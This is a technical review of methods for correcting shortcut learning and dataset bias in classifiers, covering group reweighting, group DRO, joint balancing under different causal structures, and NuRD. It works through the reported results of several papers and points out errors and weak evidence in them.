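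Weighting by (A,Y) makes the shortcut hold exactly half the time in the data as a whole, but not within each value of S. Among examples with S = 1, it overcorrects, and the shortcut goes from holding 80% of the time to holding 36% of the time. Among those with S = 0, it undercorrects, and the shortcut still holds more than half the time. A network that can detect S (the colour of the digit, for example) could therefore still do better by following the shortcut when S = 0 and doing the opposite when S = 1. Adding S to the grouping removes that opportunity, which may be why (Y,S,A) did best in the table. However, it beat (A,Y) by only 1.3 points, which is about how much results varied between seeds.

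Alloula and colleagues instead attribute the leftover problem to an unwanted correlation between S and Y, which they say weighting by (A,Y) induces. But the cell shares show that S and Y are still independent after weighting, since examples with S = 0 make up 37% of both the positives and the negatives. The weighting does change the overall balance of S, from 50/50 to 37/63. S and Y are related among examples with the same value of A, but that relation was already in the training data and the weights leave it unchanged.

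### Measuring the distance to unbiased data

The theory behind the experiment comes from Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*. They imagine an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common. A grouping is good if reweighting its groups can turn the training data into that ideal, and "imperfect" otherwise.

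One example uses CelebA, where the task is to tell blonde from dark hair and gender is the shortcut. The training data is split into two groups, which were chosen so that no pair of weights makes the four combinations of hair color and gender equally common. The first group has many dark-haired men, no blonde men, and equal numbers of dark-haired and blonde women. The second has all 1,387 blonde men in the training data, as many dark-haired men, and 48,749 dark-haired women. Giving the blonde men more weight therefore also gives more weight to the dark-haired women in their group. Accuracy on the worst combination was 40.1% with ERM, 44.2% with resampling on these two groups, and 42.9% with group DRO. With one group for each combination, resampling reached 86.8% and group DRO 86.1%.

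Alloula and colleagues turned this yes-or-no criterion into a number. For each grouping they calculated how close the weighted data can come to the unbiased data, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If u is the unbiased distribution (one eighth in each cell) and w the weighted one, then:

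KL(u‖w) = Σ u(cell) · ln[u(cell)/w(cell)]

Because the cells come in equal pairs, the sum over eight cells is a quarter of a sum over the four rows of the table. For the unweighted training data this gives:

¼ [ln(0.125/0.2375) + ln(0.125/0.0125) + ln(0.125/0.2) + ln(0.125/0.05)] = ¼ [−0.64 + 2.30 − 0.47 + 0.92] = 0.527

The largest term by far belongs to the smallest cells, which hold a tenth of what they would in unbiased data. After (A,Y) weighting the same calculation gives:

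¼ [−0.08 + 0.92 + 0.09 − 0.47] = 0.113

With (Y,S,A) groups, all four terms are zero. These results match the paper's values, which are 0.527 for ERM and for every grouping based on A, Y, S or (S,Y), or made at random, 0.113 for (A,Y), and 0 for (Y,S,A). But the formula printed in the paper reverses the order of the distributions, putting the weighted one first. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the printed formula would give about 0.344 for ERM and 0.098 for (A,Y). This error does not affect the argument much, because the main groupings keep the same order either way.

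A bound from learning theory links the divergence to performance. When the correct labelling rule is the same in both distributions, the error on the unbiased data is at most the training error plus the total variation distance between the distributions. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the cell shares. Alloula and colleagues replace it with the square root of half the divergence, which is never smaller. For ERM, the resulting bound allows the error on the unbiased data to be up to 51 percentage points above the training error, which rules out almost nothing in a task where guessing gets half the answers right.

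The distance itself is more informative, because it limits how much a model's error can rise between the training data and the unbiased data. Without weighting, the distance is 0.375. A model that used only A would reach that limit, with its error rising from 12.5% to 50%. After (A,Y) weighting, the distance is 0.171. A model that followed the shortcut for S = 0 and inverted it for S = 1 would reach that limit, with its error rising from 33% on the weighted data to 50%. After (Y,S,A) weighting, the distance is zero, and neither model would beat chance even on the weighted training data.

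Across the four data sets, lower divergence correlated strongly with better performance on the unbiased test set, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. On CelebA, the correlations between divergence and AUC were −0.83 for group DRO and −0.93 for resampling. But the divergences of the 15 groupings are clustered, with six at 0.527, eight between 0.113 and 0.189, and one at zero. The high correlations therefore mostly confirm that groupings that separate the shortcut perform better than groupings that do not. They provide little evidence that the measure can rank two groupings of the same kind.

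The calculation also requires knowing the shortcut and the make-up of the data the model will be used on. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely know either. For group DRO, the calculation also assumes the group weights that give the lowest possible divergence, but the algorithm looks for weights that reduce the highest loss, and these can be different.

### Finer groups and wrong group labels

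Splitting the groups more finely made no significant difference. Random splits should make almost no difference, because if every group is divided at random into two halves of the same make-up, giving each half equal weight is the same as giving each original group equal weight. The divergence stays at 0.113 for (A,Y) and 0.527 for (S,Y).

A second test used real categories in CivilComments. The researchers distinguished mentions of men or boys, mentions of another gender and no mention, rather than recording only whether a comment mentions gender, and divided religion into Christian, non-Christian and none. Resampling and group DRO again did about as well as with the coarse groups. Alloula and colleagues conclude that finer groups are unlikely to hurt and may help a developer who is unsure which attribute matters.

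*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports something similar for a variant of group DRO on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that marked passages of text and gave each a code and a sub-code. Grouping by code, by sub-code or by both gave similar scores. Grouping by whole document differs in principle, because every passage in a document then gets the same weight, including those the model already handles well. Fine groups are safe only if they do not cut across the distinction that matters and each has enough examples to learn from. The smallest cells in the experiment each held 1.25% of the training data, and many real combinations are rarer.

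Wrong group labels did more damage. Resampling and group DRO lost performance once more than 10% of the (A,Y) labels were wrong, but still beat ERM at 50%. At that level, they kept about half of their gain over ERM on the worst S group (74.1%, compared with 77.9% for clean labels and 70.5% for ERM). DomainInd showed a similar trend on the X-rays. In the other DomainInd and CFair experiments, performance was often below ERM at every noise level.

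The divergence account seems to explain this robustness, since it puts the resampled data at 0.116 with 10% noise and 0.189 with 50%, still far from 0.527, but these values depend on an assumption about the errors. They match a mix of the correctly weighted data and the unweighted data in proportion to the noise. At 50% noise the mix is half and half, which would be right if half of the examples in every labelled group were genuine members and the other half were drawn at random from the training data.

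Ordinary mislabelling does more damage to small groups. The two (A,Y) groups that follow the shortcut hold 43.75% of the data each, and the two that break it hold 6.25% each. Suppose half of all examples get one of the other three group labels at random. Each small group then receives so many mislabelled examples from the large ones that only a sixth of its members belong there. After resampling, the shortcut would still hold for 86% of the data, hardly less than the original 87.5%, and the divergence would be 0.47. The models did much better than the theory predicts if the errors in the experiment were of this kind. If the errors were of the gentler kind, the result is weaker evidence about the careless annotation that developers usually have to deal with.

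Two other checks support the main pattern. When the researchers weakened the shortcut in the digit data so that it held for 77.5% of the examples, all results improved, but the same groupings still did best. Reducing the digit data from 60,000 images to 7,000 made little difference.

### Did the wrong groupings do harm?

Alloula and colleagues report that some groupings are worse than no mitigation. In their 16 experiments (four methods on four data sets), they say grouping by S harmed performance in 10 and had no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two unaccounted for. They also found that random groups generally made models worse.

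The paper's theory cannot explain why resampling did harm in these results, because it predicts that resampling would have no effect. Splitting the training data by S, A or Y gives two equal halves, the four (S,Y) groups each hold a quarter of the data, and random groups should also be about equal in size. With equal groups, resampling is just ordinary training with slightly more evenly mixed batches, so its divergence is the same as for ERM.

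Group DRO can move away from equal weights. With S groups, it would tend to favour S = 1, where a model that relies on the shortcut makes more mistakes. Because the shortcut is less reliable there, the extra weight should if anything help a little. It cannot help much, because even if S = 1 received all the weight, the shortcut would still hold for 80% of the data.

On average, the reweighting methods did indeed have close to no effect. Accuracy on the worse S group was 69.4% with S groups and 69.3% with random groups, compared with 70.5% for ERM, with standard deviations between 2.0 and 2.5 points. All six groupings that ignore the shortcut came out slightly below ERM, but this consistency may not mean much because they were all compared with the same few ERM runs. If those runs happened to turn out a little well, every comparison would lean the same way. By the standard set out in the first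 section, this result counts as a failure to help.

Harm is more plausible for the methods that alter the model. Alloula and colleagues report that S groups "consistently" harmed DomainInd and CFair. If that means in every experiment, those two methods account for eight of the ten harmful cases, and resampling and group DRO together account for the other two. CFair's loss of 0.14 in AUC is also hard to attribute to chance, even though the accuracy of ERM on the unbiased digits had a standard deviation of more than five points. CFair loses performance by design because it forces the network to discard information, and there is no gain to offset that loss when the information is unrelated to the bias.

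For random groups, the researchers suggest that the methods themselves do somewhat worse than ERM on the same distribution. This is a reasonable explanation, since weighting can reduce accuracy in large networks even when the target distribution stays the same. If so, the harm comes from the method and would occur with any grouping, but the benefit of a good grouping outweighs it.

Zhou and colleagues found a clearer case of harm from the grouping itself. They trained models on about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. Annotators had labelled tweets in some dialects as abusive far more often than tweets in others, so a model could use dialect as a shortcut. With resampling, grouping by both dialect and label raised accuracy on the worst group from 34.3% under ERM to 55.4%. Grouping by dialect alone lowered it to 26.1%, about eight points below ERM. The standard deviations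 were 1.8 points for ERM and 4.1 for resampling.

The groups here differed greatly in size, so the weights did change the data. Tweets that a classifier assigned to African American or Hispanic English made up 23% of the collection, and about 60% of them were labeled "abusive", compared with 18% of the tweets in White-aligned English. Weighting the dialects equally raises the combined share of African American and Hispanic English to 50% and the overall share of abusive tweets from 27% to 39%. The link between dialect and label stays just as strong in the weighted data, and the model trains on many more examples of it. This could have caused the loss, but the paper does not test whether it did. Group DRO with the same four groups scored 35.2%, about the same as ERM.

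### Whether to act without knowing the cause

Alloula and colleagues conclude that without information about the mechanism behind a bias, it may be better not to mitigate at all. Their reweighting results support a weaker claim, that mitigation using groups chosen only because performance differs between them will often achieve nothing, and a developer who relies on it may wrongly believe the problem is solved. The results do not show that trying it is dangerous, provided the developer compares the mitigated model with ERM on data where the suspected shortcut fails.

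Developers still have to choose groups when they use a method that needs none in training, such as Just Train Twice. This method trains a model the ordinary way, identifies the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. Choosing its settings requires some group labels, and Alloula and colleagues found that its success depends on which groups are used.

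*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports that on CelebA, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%, when the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on each label. With the relevant groups available for that choice, it reached 81.1%. The gap suggests that the choice of groups can have a large effect, but the 81.1% comes from an earlier paper with its own implementation, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

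The same work includes a test of the advice not to mitigate. The researchers revealed one demographic attribute at a time and measured performance on groups defined partly by attributes they had kept hidden. Using one known attribute seems to have been much better than using none. On CheXpert, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of about 70%, whether the known attribute was race or gender, compared with 41.7% for ERM. On CivilComments, it reached between 63% and 67%, compared with 48.0% for ERM.

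Both gains need qualification. On CheXpert, retraining only the final layer on balanced labels reached 74.6% without demographic information. The main difficulty there was probably that positive cases are rare, and grouping by race or gender could help by incidentally correcting that imbalance. On CivilComments, the paper reports 63.2% for ERM in a different set of runs with a lower average accuracy, and group DRO beats that figure by at most 3.5 points.

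On GRACE, a registry of heart patients, several methods did far worse than ERM. When age was the known attribute, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, which left little room for improvement. Resampling to equal numbers of each label scored 35.4%. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples without using groups, scored 52.3%. It had scored 92.3% when the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on each label, so the drop apparently came from choosing settings by the age groups alone. A 40-point difference from that choice is surprising, and other runs might not reproduce it.

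There is also a theoretical reason for caution when groups are missing. With unlimited data, ERM finds the model with the lowest average loss, so no other model of the same type can have a lower loss on every group. If group DRO lowers the loss on one of the listed groups, the loss must rise on some other group, possibly an unlisted one. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves a limited version of this. In any division of the population into groups, there is at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups or some best solution for them is worse than ERM on the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group does worse, or show how much worse a group would do.

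A developer who suspects a shortcut but has only groups that capture it poorly can also vary the weights of examples within each group. Zhou and colleagues modified group DRO to give extra weight to the examples with the highest losses in each group. With the two poorly matched CelebA groups, this raised worst-group accuracy to 82.9%, almost as high as with ideal groups, but average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.3%. On the tweets, with groups found by automatic clustering, worst-group accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 32% to 35% for ERM, resampling and ordinary group DRO. However, the researchers chose the settings for every method by accuracy on the correct groups in the validation data, so these results still depended on knowing the shortcut.

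## Balancing the same way under four causal structures

Finding the shortcut and weighting by shortcut and label together, as the experiment by Alloula and colleagues suggests, is not always enough. Schrouff and colleagues jointly balanced the label and an attribute in data with four different causal structures, and the method fully succeeded in only one. In the other three, the model still fell short in some way, even though they had balanced the attribute they did not want it to use.

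### Causal graphs and the parts of an input

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow from cause to effect, with no loops. The graph also restricts the statistics. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

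Two variables can be associated without an arrow between them. If they share a cause, they tend to vary together, and the association disappears among cases where the cause has the same value. If they share an effect, called a collider, they can become associated among cases where the effect has the same value. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely.

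Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts, which this section calls C, B and M:

- C, the core feature, is causally connected to the label but not to the attribute. In a photograph of an animal, this is the animal itself.
- B, the background, is connected to the attribute but not to the label, like the snow or grass around the animal.
- M, the mixed part, is connected to both, like fur colour that depends on the species and on where the animal lives.

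A good model would use only C, the core feature, but the input is not divided into its three parts. The network receives an image as a grid of pixels and has to find C by itself.

The direction of causation between label and input also matters. Recognising a digit is an *anti-causal* task because the label causes the features, as when a writer means to write a 7 and so draws those strokes. Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful is a *causal* task because the text causes the rating.

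The researchers wanted a model that keeps working when the association between label Y and attribute Z changes and everything else stays the same. In symbols, the target distributions are all those of the form

P(X | Y, Z) · P′(Z | Y) · P(Y)

where P′ can be anything. They call a model risk-invariant if its average loss is the same on all of these distributions, and optimal if no other model has a lower loss. Like the joint balancing formula, this definition makes no exception for real differences in prevalence.

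### One success and three kinds of trouble

In all four graphs, a hidden common cause U links the label to the attribute (U → Y and U → Z), but the graphs otherwise differ.

| Case | Other arrows | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | Y → C, Z → B | Handwritten digits with a strip of red or blue noise |
| Reviews | C → Y, Z → B | Amazon reviews with altered words |
| Second factor | Y → C, Z → B, and a further factor V with its own visible feature, linked to Y and Z by other hidden causes | The digits with noise, plus a green cross |
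| Mixed feature | Y → C, Y → M, Z → M | Digits whose noise colour depends on both label and attribute |

In the next table, the first column of figures gives each model's results on data like its own training data. The other columns give results on test data in which the label has no association with the attribute, or with V. The equalized odds gap is the difference in the model's average output between the two attribute groups, calculated separately for each label and then averaged.

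| Case and training data | Accuracy, own kind of data | Accuracy, no association | Worst group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise, unbalanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Coloured noise, jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Second factor, jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
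| Mixed feature, jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

The paper's groups are presumably combinations of label and attribute, as elsewhere in this literature, although its formula defines the worst group by the attribute alone. That definition is inconsistent with the digit results, which combine a worst-group accuracy of 0% with an overall accuracy above 50%. The digit test data have two attribute groups of equal size, so if one had an accuracy of 0%, overall accuracy could not exceed 50%.

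**Coloured noise.** In the unbalanced data for the digit task from the first section, 95% of the digits below 5 had red noise and 90% of the rest had blue noise. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst group by more than 45 points. A simple classifier could read the noise colour with 99.6% accuracy from the internal features of the network trained on unbalanced data, but only at chance level (48.6%) from those of the network trained on balanced data.

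The researchers took clothing reviews and gave common words such as "the" and "my" one of two meaningless endings, depending on the attribute. They then fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. On shared test data where the endings were not associated with the label, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate on average than the model trained without joint balancing (58.3% against 55.8%, with standard deviations of about 1.6 points) and 31 points more accurate on the worst group. The researchers report that joint balancing greatly lowered accuracy, from 65.8% to 57.4%, but those figures come from different kinds of test data. Only the model trained without joint balancing could use the word endings to predict the label in its own test.

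The researchers had balanced the baseline's labels to correct a severe imbalance, so the table does not show that joint balancing did worse than ordinary training. Both models had accuracies below 60% once the endings were useless, which shows how little they learned from the text itself.

The second factor was a green cross at the top left or top right of each image. It was on one side for 80% of the small digits and on the other side for 90% of the large ones. Balancing the noise colour against the label left the cross usable as a shortcut, and accuracy fell by 12 points when the cross stopped predicting the label.

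**Mixed feature.** The noise was red if the digit was small and the attribute was 0, and blue otherwise. In the balanced data, all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common, but the colour still helps predict the label. If the noise is red, the digit is always small, and if it is blue, the digit is large with probability 2/3.

In the test data, the colour depended on the attribute alone. A quarter of the test images should therefore have shown a large digit with red noise, a combination that never occurred in training. The network apparently got all of these wrong. To reach 67.2% overall, it must have been right on about 90% of the rest, which matches its accuracy on data like the training data.

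This test is harsher than the change the theory covers, which alters how often each combination of label and attribute occurs but not how they affect the image. Part of the collapse comes from showing the network images that its training process could not have produced. The underlying problem would remain under the milder change, because a model that relied on colour alone would be wrong on small digits whose attribute is 1, and how common those are depends on the association.

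The results include no unbalanced baseline for the second-factor and mixed-feature cases. They show that balancing failed to produce a good model in those cases, but not that it did worse than ERM.

### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues prove that two conditions on the original data together guarantee success. Let R stand for everything in the input except the core feature, that is, B and M together. The conditions are:

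R ⊥ {Y, C} | Z  and  C ⊥ Z | Y

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given". Once the attribute is known, the rest of the input must add no information about the label or the core feature. Once the label is known, the core feature must add no information about the attribute. If both conditions hold, the best model for the balanced data is risk-invariant and optimal across all the target distributions.

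This result (Corollary 4.3) is useful when a developer can observe the parts of the input, as in a table of patient records. The more general Proposition 4.2 concerns the balanced distribution, Q. There, C must be independent of Z given Y, and C must be a sufficient statistic for the label, which means that the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction:

E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | C]

A short calculation shows why the conditions work. After balancing, the probability of a label y, given a core feature c and the rest of the input r, is proportional to:

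P(y) · P(c | y) · Σ_z P(z) · P(r | z)

The sum does not contain y, so it is the same for every label and cancels. The prediction therefore depends only on the core feature. Without balancing, the sum would contain P(z | y) instead of P(z), and P(z | y) varies with the label. The background would then help to predict the label, and a model trained by ERM would use it.

The coloured digits satisfy both conditions. The noise depends only on the attribute. The strokes are related to the attribute only through the label, so they are unrelated to it among digits with the same label. Both conditions usually hold in an anti-causal task where the association is purely spurious and the core and background features are separate.

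The green cross violates the condition on the rest of the input, because its position predicts the label even when the noise colour is known. The mixed feature violates it too, because among images whose attribute is 0, the noise is red for small digits and blue for large ones.

In the reviews, the problem is the condition on the core feature. The text and the hidden cause U both influence the rating, so the rating is a collider. Among reviews rated helpful, a weak text makes it more likely that U raised the rating. Because U is related to the attribute, the text and the attribute are related among reviews with the same rating, even though they are unrelated overall. Most causal tasks have this problem.

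In anti-causal tasks, too, the attribute can depend on other features of the image among patients with the same label. If doctors are more likely to put a drain in a large pneumothorax (collapsed lung) than in a small one, the appearance of the lung predicts the drain even among patients who all have a pneumothorax. Balancing drains against diagnoses would then not guarantee an optimal model.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation is a warning but not proof that balancing will fail. In Alloula and colleagues' experiment with online comments, for instance, annotators read each comment before judging whether it was toxic, so the text caused the label. Weighting by shortcut and label could still work because the researchers had created the association between them by selecting comments, and reweighting can undo such a selection.

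Data that meet the conditions are not enough either, because the conditions describe the best possible model and a trained network may be worse. Schrouff and colleagues add that the network's internal features must keep the information in the core feature and let the final layers ignore the rest, which balancing alone cannot ensure.

### How balancing can create a dependence

Joint balancing removes the association between label and attribute, but it can also introduce a new one. Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing can therefore differ from deleting the unwanted link from the causal graph, which is how researchers often picture it.

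Suppose the core feature C and the attribute Z are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is positive with probability 0.9 if both are 1, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Half of all examples are then positive, but the share is 70% among examples with Z = 1 and 30% among those with Z = 0.

Joint balancing weights examples whose label matches the attribute by 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 and the others by 0.25/0.15 = 1.67. As intended, positive examples then carry half of the total weight in each attribute group.

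| C | Z | Share of data before | P(Y = 1) before | Share of data after | P(Y = 1) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.90 | 20.2% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 29.8% | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.50 | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.10 | 20.2% | 0.21 |

Before balancing, C was 1 in half of each attribute group. Afterwards, P(C = 1 | Z = 1) is 0.405 and P(C = 1 | Z = 0) is 0.595. The general formula is:

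Q(C | Z) = Σ_y P(C | Z, y) · P(y)

In an anti-causal task like the coloured digits, P(C | Z, y) does not depend on Z, so the result doesn't either. Here, P(C | Z, y) does depend on Z. Among positive examples, C is 1 in 64% of those with Z = 1 and 83% of those with Z = 0, because when the attribute does not contribute to a positive label, the core feature usually does. Balancing gives extra weight to the positive examples with Z = 0.

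After balancing, the attribute is still useful to a model that can detect it. When C is 1, changing Z from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a positive label from 0.70 to 0.79. Balancing also exaggerates how strongly the core feature predicts the label. Averaged over the attribute, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) rises from 0.70 in the original data to 0.74 in the balanced data, so a model that used only C would be slightly overconfident.

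Schrouff and colleagues also checked the effect in a simulation with a similar structure. After resampling, they found no significant dependence between label and attribute (p = 0.34), but a clear one between core feature and attribute (p < 0.0001).

In their summary of the four graphs, they nevertheless mark balancing as risk-invariant for the reviews, but not as optimal. The results table supports this with the jointly balanced model's similar scores on the two tests, 57.4% and 58.3%. But neither test set had an association between label and attribute, so the similar scores are weak evidence about what would happen if an association returned.

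### Features that mix label and attribute

The mixed-feature case comes from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. They call the attribute a nuisance and weight each example by P(Y)/P(Y | Z), which equals the joint balancing formula. They point out that a model trained with these weights can safely ignore the nuisance if every feature reflects only the label or only the nuisance, but not if some features reflect both.

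One of their experiments shows the problem with just two features. The label y is 0 or 1, the nuisance z is a number, and the model sees:

x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 9
x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.01

In training, z averages 0.5 for positive examples and −0.5 for negative ones. In the test data the relation is reversed and stronger, with averages of −0.9 and 0.9. ERM was right on 84% of held-out training data but only 39% of the test data, which is worse than guessing.

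Balancing makes z independent of y, but x₂ is still the best predictor of the label because it has so little noise. In the test data, positive examples have lower z and therefore lower x₂ on average, which reverses the relationship the model learned. By direct calculation for this example, the best linear model for the balanced data would be about 46% accurate on the test data, so balancing alone would help but still leave the model worse than chance.

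A better model would add the two features, which cancels z and leaves 2y plus noise. This sum reaches 62% on the test data, much lower than 84% because the noise in x₁ is large. However, the 62% does not depend on how z relates to y.

Puli and colleagues developed a method, Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD), that looks for such combinations. It first balances the data, either by reweighting or by generating new examples. It then trains a network to compress the input into a representation r(x) that predicts the label well, with a penalty if the nuisance carries information about the label and the representation together. A second network estimates how large that dependence is. The property that matters is:

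Y ⊥ Z | r(X), in the balanced data

If this holds, the nuisance adds nothing to the prediction once the representation is known. Puli and colleagues prove that, however the relation between label and nuisance changes, the best prediction from such a representation is never worse, in expected log-likelihood, than one that ignores the input. Balancing alone does not guarantee this.

The table gives accuracies for the reweighting version of NuRD. The reference is the best accuracy possible without the nuisance, except for Waterbirds, where it is the accuracy of a model trained on data without the association.

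| Task | ERM, like training | NuRD, like training | ERM, relation reversed | NuRD, relation reversed | Reference, relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed features | 84% | 71% | 39% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured digits | 90% | 75% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Waterbirds, new split | 91% | 85% | 66% | 83% | 90% |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 89% | 75% | 37% | 61% | none |

For the X-rays, Puli and colleagues took 90% of the pneumonia images from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from another, and reversed this in the test data. They used the border of each image, which lies outside the lungs, as the nuisance instead of labeling the scanner or hospital. Group DRO could not use such an attribute, since almost every image has a different border and would form its own group.

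These gains are large, but the main experiments compare NuRD with ERM, not with balancing alone, so they do not show how much the second step adds. For the coloured digits, balancing alone should have been enough, because shape and colour are separate features. NuRD also did 6 to 15 points worse than ERM on data like the training data, so it is the worse choice if the association persists.

### Adding a penalty to balanced data

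If a balanced model still depends on the attribute, developers might add a penalty for that dependence. Schrouff and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two distributions differ. The training program computes the MMD between the model's outputs for the two attribute groups, multiplies it by a strength the developer chooses, and adds the result to the loss.

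The choice of penalty depends on the direction of causation, following earlier work by Veitch and colleagues. In anti-causal tasks, the model's outputs should be independent of the attribute among examples with the same label, while in causal tasks they should be independent of it across all examples. In the purely spurious cases, the core feature already meets the relevant independence condition in the original data, so the model can meet it too without giving up anything useful.

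The penalty had a different effect in each digit case. With coloured noise, balancing had already solved the problem and the penalty changed little. With the mixed feature, a medium-strength penalty made accuracy similar on the two kinds of test data and greatly improved it on the worst group. With the green cross, the penalty reduced the balanced model's accuracy on the worst group to chance level, and the researchers suspect the network had come to rely entirely on the cross.

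In the reviews, balancing and the penalty work against each other, as the example with two coins shows. In the original data, the core feature C is unrelated to the attribute Z, so a model that uses only C has the same average output in both groups and incurs no penalty. In the balanced data, the same kind of model would predict 0.74 when C is 1 and 0.26 when C is 0. Because C is now 1 more often when Z = 0, the model's average output would be 0.55 for Z = 0 and 0.45 for Z = 1, and it would incur a penalty.

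The penalty treats this nine-point gap as bias. The model can reduce the gap by relying less on the core feature, which wastes useful information. It could also use the attribute to offset the difference, but it would then depend on something the developer wanted it to ignore.

The review experiment fits this account. When the researchers trained on the original data with a medium or strong penalty, accuracy stayed nearly constant as they varied the association in the test data. On jointly balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy less stable. Models trained on balanced data were also less accurate across the test sets than those trained on the original data with a similar penalty. This is the paper's clearest evidence that balancing can do harm, although the comparison is with the penalty alone, not with ERM.

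### Diagnosing a failure on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues then tried to work out which problem they had in a task where they did not know the causal graph. The task was to detect blond hair in CelebA, where half of the women but only about 7% of the men are blond. They trained a VGG image network in four ways and tested each version on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst group | Equalized odds gap |
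|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% ± 9.3 | 0.243 |
| Jointly balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% ± 8.8 | 0.125 |
| Pre-trained, then jointly balanced data | 87.4% | 72.6% ± 3.7 | 0.111 |
| Original data with penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% ± 17.2 | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled accuracy on the worst group, so it mostly succeeded. But that group's accuracy was still about 16 points below the average, which suggests that one of the conditions did not hold.

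The researchers assumed the task was anti-causal and considered three explanations: poor internal features, mixed features, and a second factor. To test the first, they pre-trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If poor features were the problem, the equalized odds gap should have shrunk clearly. The gap fell only from 0.125 to 0.111, within the variation between runs.

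To tell the other two possible causes apart, they trained on the original data with the penalty. In the digit experiments, the penalty had helped when there was a mixed feature and hurt when there was a second factor. This time, accuracy on the worst group fell from 31.4% to 14.6%, so they concluded that a second factor was the more likely cause. They suggest using methods that balance all the recorded attributes at once.

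The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. The standard deviation of the 14.6% figure is larger than the figure itself, so the fall could be due to chance. A penalty that made the network label hardly anyone blond would also explain the results, since it would nearly close the equalized odds gap and leave the network poor at recognising blond people of either gender. The researchers also checked CelebA's 39 other attributes and found no major correlation with blond hair in the balanced data that could be the second factor. That factor might still be several small correlations combined, or something the dataset doesn't record.

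### If nobody knows the graph

In practice, developers seldom know the causal graph. In the digit experiments, the researchers chose the graph first and generated data to match it. Real data usually fit several graphs equally well, because reversing an arrow can leave every observable association unchanged. *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) calls building such graphs error-prone, but says that combining background knowledge with algorithms that learn from data may make them more accurate.

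Schrouff and colleagues reply that a developer without the full causal graph can still narrow down which condition fails. A developer who has labels for the attribute can balance the data, improve the features and add a penalty, then use the pattern of results to make the diagnosis. They demonstrate this on CelebA, so the strength of their reply depends on how convincing the diagnosis is there.

However, a developer can often answer part of the question without an experiment. They can usually tell from how people produced the data whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, and the direction determines which penalty is appropriate. Ruling out mixed features or a second factor is much harder.

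In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how much a small mistake in the causal graph would matter for other fairness methods. They ran algorithms that infer causal graphs on six data sets common in fairness research, such as census and criminal-justice records. The algorithms left the direction of some arrows open. In the census graph, for example, the arrow between gender and occupation could point either way.

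For each possible graph, the researchers estimated the strength of every arrow, generated new data and kept only examples that resembled the real data. They then searched for pairs of generated data sets on which a method had different effects. They measured bias as the difference between two groups in the share of positive cases that the model classifies correctly.

Two of the methods, Threshold Optimizer and Calibrated Equalized Odds, adjust a trained model's decisions for each group. Threshold Optimizer does this by setting a separate cut-off score for each group. With a logistic regression model, it widened the gap by 0.27 in one census data set and narrowed it by 0.10 in the other, although the underlying graphs were similar. Its effect was robust in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and data set. The effect of Calibrated Equalized Odds was robust in 2 of 15.

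The four cases that the paper identifies as robust for Threshold Optimizer are not very reassuring. The method changed the gap by at most 0.03 in either direction, so its effect was stable mainly because it was small.

The effect of choosing which features to include also depended on the graph. On one version of the census data, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap by 0.15. On a version with a different arrow direction, leaving out features narrowed the gap in every case the researchers tried. The effects varied much less when they applied the same practices to the original data sets, without generating alternatives. A developer who tests a method on a single data set may therefore overestimate how reliable it is.

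This is only indirect evidence about balancing, because Monjezi and colleagues did not test reweighting. They also searched for the pairs that differed most, so their failure rates do not show how often a method would fail in ordinary use. Some pairs had the same arrows and differed only in how strong those arrows were. Their graphs also assume that there are no hidden common causes, but a hidden common cause produces the unwanted association in all four of Schrouff and colleagues' graphs.

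## Groups that capture only part of the problem

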